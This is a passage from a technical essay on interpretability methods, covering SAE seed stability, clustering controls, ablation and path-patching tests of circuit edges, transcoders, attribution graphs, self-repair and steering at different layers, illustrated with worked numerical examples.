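At layer 19, a trained SAE and one with random directions get nearly the same editing score. A successful edit there would therefore add little support to a successful edit at layer 12, where the trained SAE does clearly better.

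Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe their baselines as matching trained SAEs. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 on finding a concept with a single latent, and in 20 of 30 on editing. The closest baseline is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a perpendicular direction learned in training. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which limits that component to at most 0.31, the editing score at layer 12 was 0.68, still not far below the trained SAE's 0.72.

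Using the same random starting values for SAEs at different layers could also create agreement between the layers. In one SAE, the directions still had cosine similarities of around 0.8 with their starting values after 10% of training. Suppose SAEs at layers 16 and 22 share starting values, and every direction ends up that close to its start. If the changes at the two layers are unrelated, latents with the same index will have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, whereas unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. A search by direction would then find thousands of matches caused by the shared starting values. Using a different seed for each layer prevents this.

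### A second seed at each layer

SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs by direction and found that many latents in one had no close counterpart in the other. Such a latent may still describe something in the network, but its label and measured effect depend partly on the training run.

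Even latents with similar directions can be active on different inputs, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared their effects. The experiments used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five SAEs from different seeds in each setting. Li ablated a latent, then separately ablated its match in another SAE, and recorded the changes δ and δ′ in the model's output. The measure of disagreement is

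Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if this is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 11.9% of the pairs passed. At layer 11, 40.5% passed with dictionaries of the same size and 69.9% with dictionaries half as large. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Similar directions were not enough for a pass, since 208 of the 512 closest matches at layer 6 failed.

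Factors other than depth may have contributed to the rise. On an average token, 552 latents were active in the layer 6 SAEs, compared with 76 in the smaller dictionaries at layer 11. Li had also used the equal-sized layer 11 dictionaries to develop the test. However, the later layers do not seem to cause most of the failures at layer 6. Comparing only the vectors the two latents add at layer 6 correctly predicted the outcome for all but 34 of 2,560 pairs.

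*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) reports a trend in the other direction in a six-layer transformer that writes molecules as strings of symbols. The study compared SAEs of different sizes. In early layers, the average cosine similarity between matched latents was above 0.92, but fewer latents had a counterpart in deeper layers. Varadi et al. suggest that larger dictionaries may split broad concepts into narrower ones in deeper layers. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. They also don't establish a general rule about depth, so the result of a seed check at layer 22 can't be assumed to hold at layer 16.

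Comparing two SAEs for the same layer, at each of the two layers, also gives a scale for judging the match between layers. Suppose 45% of layer 16 latents have a match in a second SAE for layer 16, and the share is the same at layer 22. Shuffled activations, which have no real correspondence, give 5%. If 43% of layer 16 latents have a match at layer 22, the two layers are about as similar as the method can detect. A result of 25% would be halfway between the two benchmarks. Without these benchmarks, a researcher might mistake 43% for a failure to replicate.

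### Clusters in data that has none

Some researchers look for groups of prompts or latents instead of single features, often with k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm returns k clusters from practically any data. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The goal is to minimise the squared distances between points and their centres.

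K-means divides data into k clusters even when the data has no groups. If points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k-means with k = 2 splits them at 0.5 and puts the centres at 0.25 and 0.75. The variance falls from 1/12 overall to 1/48 within each half, so the two clusters "explain" 75% of the variance. With k = 3, the clusters explain 89%. Finding three clusters at both layer 16 and layer 22 may therefore reflect only the researcher's choice of k = 3 at both layers.

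Finding the same prompts in the same clusters at both layers is stronger evidence, but this can also happen without real clusters. Suppose the layers in between move each of the evenly spread points by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction. The algorithm again cuts near 0.5, and only points close to the cut change sides. About 97% of the prompts stay in the same cluster because the residual stream has preserved their positions.

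As a control, the researcher can shuffle each coordinate separately across the prompts, which keeps each coordinate's values but breaks up the combinations of values across coordinates, and then run k-means again. Real clusters should explain more variance than the clusters found in the shuffled data. However, a long, smooth cloud of points without any groups may also pass this test, because shuffling removes ordinary correlations too. A stricter control draws artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real ones, as Li did to train some of the control SAEs.

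For two layers, the artificial data must also preserve the relation between the layers. The researcher can reduce each layer's activations to a few main dimensions, join the two vectors for each prompt, and match the covariance of the joined vectors. The layer 16 and layer 22 parts of each artificial prompt are then as closely correlated as in the real model, but the artificial data has no groups. If 97% of the artificial prompts also stay in the same cluster, the agreement is no evidence that the groups exist. Creating the artificial data separately for each layer would destroy the relation between them, and almost any real result would exceed the control.

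### Prompts that share a cue

Even a stable latent in a trained model can have the wrong label at every layer if all the prompts share a surface cue. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that automatic labels come entirely from the texts on which a latent is active. The labelling system therefore can't separate two properties that always occur together in those texts. Heap and colleagues found a latent in a random network that is active on the word "Christian", both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. Its automatic label mentions religion, although the network had learned nothing about religion.

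In the running example, every France prompt contains the word "France". A latent for the word and a latent for the country would both fit the label "mentions France". The control needs prompts that use the word without referring to the country, or refer to the country without using the word. The table gives invented activations for the two latents.

| Prompt | Contains "France" | Concerns the country | Layer 16 latent | Layer 22 latent |
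|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | yes | yes | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Our dentist in Ohio, Dr France, is | yes | no | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| The country with the Eiffel Tower is | no | yes | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| The capital of Italy is | no | no | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The two latents look the same on the first and last prompts. The middle two prompts show that the layer 16 latent follows the word and the layer 22 latent follows the country. The researcher would have to drop the claim of having found one feature twice. A more interesting hypothesis would be that the layers in between compute which country the text is about from the word and other clues.

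The researcher should run the same prompts through both layers, so that differences in the text can't explain differences between the latents. They should write the prompts before looking at the activations and include several of each kind, since the dentist prompt has its own peculiarities. Changing the surface form can also produce text unlike what the model was trained on. Varadi and colleagues rewrote molecules as different strings for the same chemical structure. The two versions activated almost the same latents at the first layer, with an overlap of about 0.97, but the active latents differed more in deeper layers. The deeper latents may depend on the order of the symbols. But the model had trained on only one standard way of writing each molecule, so unfamiliar input could explain part of the difference. In the France example, the researcher could check for this by testing whether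 the model still answers ordinary questions correctly when they use the new wording.

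## From agreement between layers to a connected circuit

Ablating the two "mentions France" latents can provide evidence that both are nodes in a circuit, but not that they are connected. An edge between them requires the layer 16 latent to affect the answer through the layer 22 latent. Instead, each latent could promote "Paris" separately, or the layer 22 latent could do almost nothing until the layer 16 latent fails.

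### Four ways to arrange two components

Call the earlier component A and the later one B. Suppose the normal logit difference is 4 and would be 1 without the pair, because other parts of the model favour "Paris" slightly. The table gives invented results for four arrangements. In the last column, the researcher ablates A but keeps B at the activation it had on an ordinary run.

| Arrangement | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Ablate A, hold B at its normal value |
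|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (A acts only through B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two additive copies | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Backup (B takes over from A) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| A later part needs both A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the chain, B adds 3 points, but only if A is active, so ablating either one removes all 3. Ablating A while holding B at its normal value has no effect. In the case of two copies, A and B each add 1.5 points and don't affect each other. In the backup case, A normally adds 2.8 points and B only 0.2, but B's contribution rises to 2.8 when A is ablated. Holding B at its normal value prevents that rise.

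The effect of a single ablation doesn't identify the arrangement, because it also depends on how much the pair contributes. A weak chain that contributes only 1.5 points would leave 2.5 after either ablation, the same as the copies. Two minor components that contribute 0.2 points each would leave 3.8, the same as the backup. Ablating both components together distinguishes the arrangements in each case. It leaves 2.5 with the weak chain but 1 with the copies, and 3.6 with the minor components but 1 with the backup.

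A convenient summary is

overlap = drop from ablating A + drop from ablating B − drop from ablating both

which is 3 for the chain in the table, 0 for the copies and −2.6 for the backup. The overlap only makes sense on a scale where separate contributions add up. If "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, logit differences of 4, 2.5 and 1 correspond to probabilities of 98.2%, 92.4% and 73.1% for "Paris". Ablating one copy then costs 5.8 percentage points and ablating both costs 25.1, so a researcher who measured probabilities would mistake two additive copies for a backup.

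A positive overlap doesn't prove that A feeds B. In the last row of the table, A might represent that the text is about France, and B that the question asks for a capital. A later part might need both to produce "Paris". All three ablations give the same results as the chain even though A and B aren't connected, and only the last column distinguishes the two cases.

### Testing the edge

The simplest test of an edge is to ablate A and measure the change in B's activation. B's activation falls if A and B form a chain, rises if B is a backup for A, and stays the same in the other two arrangements. If it falls, A influences B, but perhaps only through a third component.

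Ablating A while holding B at its normal value then shows how much of A's effect on the answer depends on B. Suppose ablating A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, but only to 3 when B is held fixed. About 2 points of the 3-point drop then go through B, and about 1 goes through other routes. The split is approximate because a network is not linear, and holding B fixed creates a combination of activations that may never occur in normal use.

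Path patching changes a single connection instead of a whole component. With the France and Italy prompts, it works as follows:

1. Run both prompts and store the activations.
2. Take B's input from the France run and replace only A's contribution to it with A's contribution from the Italy run.
3. Compute what B would output from this altered input.
4. Run the France prompt again with that output in place of B's normal one, and let the later layers respond.

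Everything else that reads A still receives A's France value. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 2, the direct edge from A to B accounts for 2 of the 4 points. To include indirect routes, the researcher also lets the layers between A and B respond to the change in step 2.

The choice between direct and total effects matters when drawing a circuit. If A affects B only through C, A still has a total effect on B, but adding an edge from A to B would count the same influence twice. Arora and colleagues compared direct-effect and total-effect scores for edges between neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the verb must agree with the subject. They started from the 1,000 most important neurons, kept the edges with the highest scores and ablated the rest. Direct-effect scores gave better circuits, which recovered over 80% of the model's performance with about 100,000 edges, too many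 for anyone to check individually by hand.

A feature that merely persists in the residual stream can pass several of these tests, because removing it at layer 16 also removes it at layer 22, just as in a chain. The researcher can tell the two apart by removing the layer 16 latent while holding the outputs of layers 17 to 22 at their normal values. Suppose the layer 22 latent normally has an activation of 6 and falls to 0.5 when the later layers are free to respond. If it also falls to 0.5 when their outputs are fixed, the stream carried the feature. If it stays near 6, those layers computed it from the layer 16 latent.

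### Connecting weights

Researchers can also look for an edge in the network's weights. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues did this for curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at a particular orientation, in InceptionV1. The weights between successive layers showed that a later curve detector receives positive input from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation and negative input from those with the opposite one. Because InceptionV1 has no residual stream that could carry the earlier detectors' outputs forward unchanged, similar detectors in two of its layers are better evidence of computation than similar latents in two layers of a transformer.

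For two dictionary entries A and B in a transformer, the corresponding number is the virtual weight, the dot product of the direction A writes and the direction B reads. If A's activation is 5 and the virtual weight is 0.8, A adds 4 to B's input. A persistent feature will usually have a large virtual weight too, because the two directions are nearly the same. A large weight therefore shows that A can pass a signal to B, but not that the model computes anything between them.

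In practice, superposition also gives unrelated features large virtual weights that the model never uses. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the weights between features with their activations on about 150 million tokens. Even among the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. Their remedy is to multiply the virtual weight V from feature i to feature j by a measure of how often the two are active together,

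V × average(aᵢaⱼ) / average(aⱼ)

where a is a feature's activation. Most of the strongest connections then made sense for a feature that promotes the names of games. But the correction hides inhibition. If feature i always switches feature j off, the two are never active together and the corrected weight is zero, however important the connection is.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

The MLP's non-linear function is another obstacle to tracing edges. An SAE describes the activations at one place, so tracing how one latent influences a later one means going through all the neurons in between. A transcoder instead describes the MLP's computation, by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input as a sparse sum of features. Researchers can therefore substitute the transcoder for the MLP.

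In the cross-layer version, whose features can also write to later layers, the prediction for the MLP output of layer L is

ŷ(L) = Σ W(k→L) a(k)

where a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, W(k→L) contains the directions they write at layer L, and the sum runs over all layers k up to L. Ameisen and colleagues call the network with its MLPs replaced in this way the replacement model. With their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. They had selected prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence, so these were harder than average text.

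To study a single prompt, researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values from the original run. The adjusted model reproduces the original output exactly, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

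Fixing the attention patterns makes the sums exact but removes part of the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction without showing why any head attended to it. A head attends to it because the word just before it, "Aunt", matches the current word, and an induction circuit performs this matching.

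The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the original model and compare the results with the graph. But their procedure clamps the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and they point out that this nearly guarantees agreement for direct edges. If the graph shows A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a token, then inhibiting A will lower B almost by construction, so the informative results are the effects on C and the token.

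Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second of ablating the first. Some of that agreement may come from the direct effects that the procedure nearly guarantees. A broader test made the same change to the original and the adjusted model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over further layers. An edge between neighbouring layers is therefore more trustworthy than a claimed route from layer 16 to layer 22.

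### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. (Lindsey was also the first author of the crosscoder study.) Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

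The graph contained features for Dallas, for Texas, for capitals, for saying a capital and for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and found a path from Dallas to Texas to "Austin". A second path, from the capital features, joins it. The graph also had a shortcut that works alongside the two steps. The researchers fixed the groups and labels before measuring any interventions.

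Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features for saying "Austin", but left those for saying a capital largely unaffected. The model then answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting the capital features weakened the features for saying a capital and barely changed the Texas ones. The two paths are therefore at least partly separate. Such selective effects would be surprising if the interventions had only disrupted the model in general.

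In another experiment, inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". This is good evidence that later parts of the model use the represented state to choose a capital, because general damage would be unlikely to produce the right capital of a different state. Some of the other swaps needed stronger activation, notably when the replacement wasn't a US state.

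The inhibition experiments support the first link, from Dallas to Texas, and the swap supports the second, from Texas to the answer. Neither measures how much the shortcut contributes. To measure that, one could inhibit the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal values. Any remaining drop in the score for "Austin" would come from routes that bypass the Texas features.

In their interventions, Lindsey and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their normal values because setting them to zero often changes the output too little. A strong negative value can show that a feature is able to influence the answer, but it overstates how much the feature normally contributes. The example was also selected from the successes, which were about a quarter of the prompts they tried, where the graphs gave them satisfying insight.

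Arora and colleagues repeated the study with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and different units, MLP neurons. For the Dallas question, their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions. The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched the categories from the earlier study. They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas neurons produced the capitals of other states.

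In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron at layer 23 could turn the top answer from the capital into the state. A quirk of one transcoder or an accident of one model can't explain results like these in both studies, so the replication adds more evidence than a second layer of Haiku would have. But it supports the circuit's nodes better than its edges. The researchers chose the 23 neurons with the six categories already in mind, and steering a group tests its effect on the answer, not on the next group.

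### Edges based on correlation

Some researchers draw edges between latents that are active together. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, using a separately trained SAE for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each prompt, they kept the latents that were among the five most active in their layer on at least one token. They connected two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. After removing latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a component. One prompt might yield one component for China and another for capital cities.

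The components strongly affect the model's output. When Deng and colleagues ablated the China component and amplified the Nigeria component, the model gave Nigeria's capital when asked for China's. Such swaps between countries succeeded in 96% of cases, and swaps between relations, such as from capital to currency, in 93%. With only the most influential latent of each component, both rates fell to 83%. The method worked much less well for transforming verbs, where the rates were 48% and 23%.

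These results are good evidence that the groups of latents matter, but they don't test the edges within a group, because Deng and colleagues intervened on whole components and single latents rather than on connections. In the table of arrangements, ablating both components leaves 1 in every row. A successful ablation of a whole group is therefore compatible with a chain, several copies, a backup or one persistent feature. The advantage over a single latent could also arise because changing a feature at many layers is a larger intervention than changing it at one.

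The correlation threshold makes persistence especially likely to appear as an edge. If two latents in adjacent layers are active only on the word "France" in a 30-token prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, however strongly each activates and whatever connects them. Eight of the ten country components begin at the first layer, and some span nearly all of the layers, as one would expect if the stream carried information about the country's name. Showing that such a component is a circuit would require ablating a latent at one layer and measuring its neighbour at the next, while holding what the layer in between writes at its normal value.

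### When a transcoder skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders have the opposite weakness, as they can remove an edge that the model really uses. A small hand-built network shows how. It has two MLP layers, no attention, and four inputs a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It must output 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

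where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Either e or f is 1 if the first pair differs, and either g or h is 1 if the second pair does. The second layer then computes

y = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. This is a chain, because the second layer reads what the first has written.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But under enough pressure towards sparsity, its second-layer features were never active. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. A separate transcoder for the second layer did learn to read e, f, g and h.

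A one-step solution is possible because the same answers come from the sum

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

with one term for each input that should give 1. An edge test exposes the difference. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the network has e = 1 and g = 1, so y = 1. If one sets e to zero between the layers, y falls to 0, while the one-step formula still gives 1 because it never uses e.

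The training objective favours the shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty for feature activity is

λ Σ tanh(k × ‖wᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the activation of feature i, wᵢ joins all the directions it writes at different layers into one long vector, and λ and k are constants. For small values, tanh is nearly proportional to its input. Four features with an activation of 1 that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer then cost about 4 units. One feature that writes such a vector to all four layers costs about √4 = 2. If both describe the outputs equally well, training will prefer the single feature, even if the model computes the four outputs one after another. Charging for the length of each layer's vector separately would remove this discount, but whether it would make the graphs more faithful is an open question.

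In language models, the evidence is preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while separate per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, but in graphs from separate transcoders they were spread fairly evenly across layers. The two methods also led to different explanations of how Gemma recites the MIT software licence. The graph from separate transcoders included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs that helped to predict "sell", while the cross-layer graph suggested plain memorisation.

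Nobody knows the true circuit in these cases, so the extra step could be an artifact of the separate transcoders. A lookup table that covers 16 inputs may also be impractical for the variety of ordinary language. The Dallas graph still included its Texas step, and Arora and colleagues found Texas neurons without a transcoder. So a middle step that appears in a cross-layer graph and holds up when tested by intervention is reasonable evidence for a chain, but its absence is only weak evidence against one.

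Ameisen and colleagues give an example of what merging features can hide. The model completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". Separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features for this prompt, which the cross-layer version merged into features at layer 1. Merging loses nothing important if the seven were only copies. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph leaves this out. If the original model works this way, the graph is wrong about the mechanism even though it predicts the right answer.

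### What the dictionaries leave out

Edges can also run through the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to describe. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as circuit nodes. They studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does" and not "do". The errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, while removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

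The error terms were not enough to do the task alone, since ablating only a few features from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even with every error term in place. Both the features and the error terms therefore seem necessary, which would make sense if some of the error terms carry unfinished steps in the computation of later features.

Preliminary experiments on Gemma 2 2B with similar sentences support this idea. Removing nearly all the residual-stream errors at the last token left only 13% of the model's normal performance. Restoring the 25 most important features at layer 18 to their normal values raised this to about 60%, and restoring features at layer 19 as well raised it to about 80%. Much of the errors' influence therefore seems to pass through features that the later SAEs can describe. The experiment doesn't show what the errors contained, which could have been several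 ordinary features that the earlier SAEs missed.

Attribution graphs have the same gap. Error nodes send influence forward but have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

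For the two "mentions France" latents, the researcher could therefore run the edge test twice, ablating the layer 16 latent both times. The first run lets everything in layers 17 to 22 respond, and the second holds the reconstruction errors in those layers at their normal values. If the layer 22 latent falls from 6 to 1 in the first run but only to 4 in the second, about 3 of the 5 points depend on changes that the dictionaries do not describe. The connection between the latents would be real, but the researcher could explain less than half of it.

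## Why the same mechanism can show a weaker effect at one layer

In the invented example, ablating the "mentions France" latent lowers the logit difference by 1.5 at layer 22 and by 0.2 at layer 16. These figures share a unit but aren't directly comparable, because each measures how much of a change remains when it reaches the output. That depends on the latent, the layers between it and the output, the norm of the residual stream, and how well each dictionary describes its layer. The drop of 0.2 could also be due to chance, since it was measured on only twelve prompts.

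### Unfinished features and features already used

A feature can be present at layer 16 and still be removed by later layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the two additions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both additions have length 10, this means the second cancels 2 units of the first. The pattern appears mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and not between layers that are further apart.

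The cancellation is selective. Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation of the next layer's response to examine the directions in which the first layer had written most. The next layer completely removed changes in some of these directions and amplified them by about half in others. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one, which has more context, removes those that don't fit, but they did not test this. If they are right, an SAE at layer 16 will include latents for candidates that layer 17 removes, and ablating one of these would have little effect. This explanation doesn't apply to GPT-2 or the Phi models, which don't show the pattern.

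A later layer can also show the weaker effect, because the model has already used the feature. Suppose a head in layer 18 copies the information about France from the word "France" to the last position, where the model forms its answer. Ablating the latent at "France" would then matter at layer 16 but hardly at all at layer 22, even if the latent were equally active at both layers. At the last position, ablating it would matter at layer 22 but hardly at all at layer 16. Comparing layers at a single position can therefore make a feature seem less important at one layer when its information has only moved to another position.

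### Repair by later components

When later components compensate for an ablation, the measured effect underestimates the ablated part's direct contribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews earlier work on this compensation, also called self-repair. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described it between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to the rescaling of the residual stream and part to a few neurons that normally counteract an earlier head but do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that the process was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

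Rescaling can repair damage because removing a component usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes everything that remains larger. If the stream has length 100 and the removed part has length 30 and is perpendicular to the rest, the rest ends up about 5% larger after rescaling than it would have been without the removal.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of what looks like repair is an opposition that was there all along. They had four models of seven to nine billion parameters judge whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to a series of values, or doses, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. A dose λ of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement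 of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later direction r was close to a straight line,

E(λ) = c + γλ

where c and γ are constants for that direction. (The constant c can differ between true and false statements.) If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which pushes against the core neuron on an ordinary run and pushes less as the neuron's signal weakens. Of the 81 directions, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved with the core. The other 13 had no reliable slope.

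Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. A component that switches on only when the core fails would have produced a step instead of a line. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. But the intervention swaps a neuron's value and need not shorten the stream, so rescaling could explain a larger share of the response to ordinary ablations. The experiment also covered only one task and used directions chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere.

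In the France example, suppose the layer 16 latent adds 1.5 points to the logit difference through its own routes, and counterweights in layers 18 and 20 subtract 1.3 in response. Ablating the latent removes both effects, so the logit difference falls by 0.2. The counterweights run before layer 22, so an ablation there can't change their output. The 0.2 is the correct figure for the layer 16 latent's net effect on an ordinary run, but it understates what the latent adds through its own routes. With a true backup, which does nothing until the latent fails, 0.2 would understate both quantities.

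Earlier ablations are not always followed by more repair, even though an ablation at layer 16 leaves more layers to respond than one at layer 22. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined models that make predictions from tables of data. In one of them, TabPFN(2.5), performance sometimes fell just after a skipped layer and then recovered, but it typically did not recover when the skipped layer was an early one. The size of the disturbance may not predict repair either. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in MambaVision, an image model, depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on how large a change its removal made.

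### A longer residual stream

Because each block reads a rescaled copy of the stream, a change of fixed size counts for less where the stream is longer. In many recent models the rescaling is

xᵢ → gᵢxᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε)

where gᵢ is a learned constant and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In Gemma-2-2B, according to Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, the length is about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. Adding a vector of length 15 would be a change of 20% at layer 22 and 8% at layer 24.

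Growth in the residual stream's norm matters most for experiments that add or subtract a fixed amount. An ablation removes whatever the feature contributes, so if that contribution has grown in proportion to the stream, the relative change is the same at both layers. The effect of an early ablation can still weaken before the output. Unless later layers amplify the change, it affects the next few layers at nearly full strength but the last layers less, because the stream has a larger norm by then.

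### A dictionary that fits one layer worse

SAE quality can vary widely within one model. When Li and Subramani built circuits from latents in Gemma-2-2B, they used a separate SAE from the public Gemma Scope collection for each of the 26 layers. On their task prompts, the share of variance the SAE left unexplained ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. They held the SAE's reconstruction error fixed when they ablated a latent, so any part of a feature the SAE had missed stayed in the residual stream.

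Suppose a feature contributes 3 points to the logit difference at each of two layers, but the latent for it captures 90% of the feature at one layer and 50% at the other. Ablating each latent would lower the logit difference by 2.7 points at the first layer and 1.5 at the second, although the model relies on the feature equally at both. A similar gap appears if one dictionary has a single latent for France and the other splits that feature across three latents.

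An SAE with an unexplained share of 0.53 can still describe country names well and describe something else in the same prompts badly. The share also depends on the text and the SAE. The trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested at layer 19 of the same model explained 89% of the variance. A researcher therefore has to measure the fit on the prompts in the experiment, ideally for the feature in question.

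### Steering at different depths

Steering means amplifying a feature and observing the change in behaviour, and its results also vary with depth. Ronge and colleagues found that steering with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 was sensitive to the choice of layer, the strength of the intervention and context.

Khan and colleagues measured how much they had to amplify individual latents to raise the model's refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. At each layer, they picked latents that affected the output and were more active on safety-related requests than on neutral text. The table gives the share of latents that never produced this increase, with coefficients of up to 20.

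| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Latents tested | Never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 100 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 100 | 27% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 75 | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 100 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 300 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | 300 | 0% |

In both Gemma models, the latents were harder to steer at the deeper layer. In Llama, the share of latents that failed did not rise with depth, although the average coefficient needed rose slightly, from 6.1 to 6.7. Llama may not have been tested deep enough, since its layer 23 is shallower, as a fraction of model depth, than any layer where Gemma latents often failed.

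The latents differ at each layer, so the table does not show that one feature becomes harder to steer with depth. The share of failures also depends on how large an increase in refusals is required. With a larger dictionary at layer 20 of the 2B model, it rose from 3% to 30% as the required increase went from 5 to 20 points. The automatic count of refusals is also unreliable. It missed more than 40% of them in a check, and at the highest coefficient it agreed with an independent judge only half the time.

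Norm growth does not obviously explain the Gemma results. Khan and colleagues report that a given steering coefficient produced a larger push when the residual stream had a larger norm. They attribute the garbled output at layer 24 of the 2B model to this larger push, but it was no larger relative to the stream. Their steering formula does not include the scaling, so there is some doubt about what they did. The dictionaries may explain part of the difference. Latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary were generally easier to steer, and in both Gemma models the latents at the deeper layer were less similar to their neighbours on average.

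In Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, depth seems to affect the direction of an effect more than its size. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, took 14 SAE features that are more active in mature immune cells, multiplied each one's activation by five in immature cells, and measured whether the output moved towards the gene pattern of mature cells.

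| Layer | Features | Average shift per feature (thousandths) | Cells that moved towards maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2.8 to +0.3 | 8–54% |
| 5 | 2 | −0.8 to +2.8 | 43–91% |
| 11 | 4 | −1.5 to −0.2 | 0–44% |
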